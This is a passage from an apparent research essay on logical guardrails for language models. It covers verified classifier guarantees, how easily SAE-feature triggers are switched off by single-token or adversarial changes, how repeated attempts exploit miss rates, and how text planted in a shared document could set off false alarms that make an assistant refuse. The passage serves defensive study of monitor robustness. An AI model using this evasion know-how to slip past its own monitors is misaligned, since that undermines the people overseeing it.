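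After each stage of training, a program searches all possible inputs for a pair that violates one of the guarantees. If it finds one, the training procedure adds a constraint that rules out that violation and adjusts the classifier. This repeats until the search proves that no violation exists. The guarantees therefore hold for every input, including ones unlike the training data.

One guarantee, called redundancy, sets a minimum size for the hitting set. For a detector of spam accounts on Twitter, Chen and colleagues put eight features that spammers can easily change into four groups, covering the profile, tweet count, links, and mentions of other users. If the classifier is at least 98% confident that an account is spam, changing features in only one group can't change that classification. The guarantee doesn't cover less confident detections.

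They also allowed some signs of harmlessness that cost money to fake. An account with more followers looks less suspicious, because prices on an underground forum rose with follower count. Accounts with usernames of up to four characters were also expensive, averaging $1,598 compared with $298 for those with longer names.

With five guarantees, the spam detector had a true positive rate of 81.6% and a false positive rate of 2.4%, compared with 87.0% and 2.3% for an ordinary classifier. The median training time was 29 hours for detectors with guarantees and about a minute for ordinary ones.

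Short Boolean rules are easier to verify. A computer can check a 20-trigger rule on all of its roughly one million input patterns and prove, for example, that a single trigger failure can't stop the rule from firing when at least four triggers are true. But an attacker controls the text, and the proof doesn't cover how the text affects the triggers.

### How stable are triggers in a language model?

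A malware detector can often assume that added code leaves existing features unchanged. In a language model, the activation at each token depends on all the tokens before it, so text placed before the harmful part can change that part's activations, and there is no guarantee that the triggers will still fire. Text added later can't undo a trigger that stays true once it has fired, as GAVEL's do. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes a similar guarantee for logs of a running program, where new lines can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious.

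Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much SAE features in two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3-8B changed when one word of a short text changed. When another language model replaced a word with a synonym, only 66% to 73% of the most active features remained among the most active, but none of the individual features the researchers had selected switched off. Strong features therefore seem fairly stable under ordinary rewording, although the whole set of active features is not.

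Worst-case changes had a much larger effect. On Gemma-2-9B, changing a single token switched off about 90% of the selected features. Changes meant to alter as many features as possible left only 20% to 30% of the most active ones. Probes on the raw activations could still recognise the general subject or tone of the text, and their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points across the three models. The changes targeted the SAE features and not the probes, so these results aren't a fair comparison of the two.

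These figures may exaggerate the problem for a guardrail. Most of the texts had 20 tokens or fewer, so one token was a substantial part of each, and Li and colleagues read the features at a single position. A trigger that checks every token of a long conversation has more chances to fire. But the selected features included the most active ones, and a trigger barely above its threshold should be easier to switch off.

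The results also weaken the case for using OR to protect a rule. If one change can replace most of the active features, the triggers in A OR B OR C may all fail at once. Triggers that work in different ways, such as an SAE feature, a trained probe and a classifier that reads the text, would probably be harder to evade with one change.

Triggers can also fail when nobody is trying to evade them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested features on new texts that language models wrote to share the semantic properties of each feature's most activating texts. Many features that were easy to interpret often failed to fire on the new texts, which human reviewers confirmed resembled the originals. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger, across seven types of SAE. A larger SAE may therefore give a rule's author triggers that are more precise but miss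 more cases.

A persistent attacker can benefit from a rule's ordinary misses, because only one message needs to get through. If errors are independent, the phishing AND of three triggers catches 85.7% of harmful messages. If an attacker sent ten versions of a message and each had an independent chance of being missed, the probability that at least one would get through is 79% for the AND and 7% for "any two of three". Real versions would resemble each other, so both probabilities are probably too high. The AND would also raise about nine alarms across the ten versions, so an owner who tracks alarms by account could step in before the attacker succeeds. Such tracking matters for learned monitors too, since adaptive attackers have evaded both probes and monitors based on features.

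### Secrecy and deliberate false alarms

Attackers can test their methods in private against a published rule, as they can with Sigma rules, but only if they can also run its triggers. Microsoft runs its classifiers in the cloud, so attackers have to test against a service where the company can observe them. A guardrail's owner could similarly publish the formulas and keep the detectors and thresholds private, though this protects little if the rule depends on an incidental trigger that anyone can identify from its name. Incer and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole classifier, so their guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy. They also expect malware authors to have little reason to cause false alarms. Attackers may have more reason to do so when a guardrail ends conversations, because they could plant text in a shared document to make an assistant refuse to work on it. The ranking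 of formulas reverses for this attack, because one planted trigger sets off an OR, while an AND needs all of them. If the rule has no NOT, the owner can't cancel the alarm from within the formula.
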